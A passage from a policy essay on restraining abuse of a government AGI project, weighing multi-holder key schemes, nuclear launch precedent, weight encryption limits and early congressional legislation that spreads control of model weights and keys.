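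Requiring three of five holders to agree would stop more abuses and block fewer proper orders than relying on one holder. Requiring all five would stop nearly every abuse, but it would also block about four in ten proper orders, which could be disastrous during an attack. The percentages are invented, and treating the holders' decisions as independent is optimistic. If all five owed their jobs to the same president, they might give in together, and five holders would be little better than one.

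Nuclear weapons raise a similar problem. As Gibbons points out in War on the Rocks, some other nuclear-armed countries involve more than one person in a decision to launch, while the American president decides alone. The United States accepted that arrangement because the president might have only minutes to decide. Retraining an AI system or extending a law can usually wait a day, so the case for letting one person decide is much weaker.

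Encryption protects a model only while it is stored. The chips must decrypt the model to run it, and someone who controls the building may then be able to copy it. Engineers could design chips that stop working without regular approval from several keyholders. Nobody has yet shown that such a system would withstand a government that owned the data centre and had months to defeat it.

The last option is to write the rules early, before anyone has the power to ignore them. Lawmakers who don't know which party will run the project have a good reason to restrain both, and Congress still controls money and permissions the project would need. The White House accord relies instead on voluntary promises, which the companies and the president can abandon without a vote. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bomb, and kept much of the wartime secrecy.

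But early rules are partly guesses. Congress wrote in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that nobody could yet know how atomic energy would change society, so any law would need revising from time to time. AGI laws will need revising too, but if Congress can easily improve a law, it can also easily weaken it. One Congress can't stop the next from repealing an ordinary statute. A constitutional amendment would bind later Congresses, but it usually needs the approval of two-thirds of both chambers and then 38 states, and that much support would be hard to win for a technology that doesn't exist yet.

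An early law would therefore do the most good by distributing physical control of the weights and keys. If several companies already have recent weights, and a court and the opposition already hold keys, a president who wants to remove those safeguards has to take them from people who can refuse, sue or tell the press, which is harder than ignoring a statute. Distributing the weights and keys would also give spies more targets, and Congress would have to decide how much of that risk to accept.
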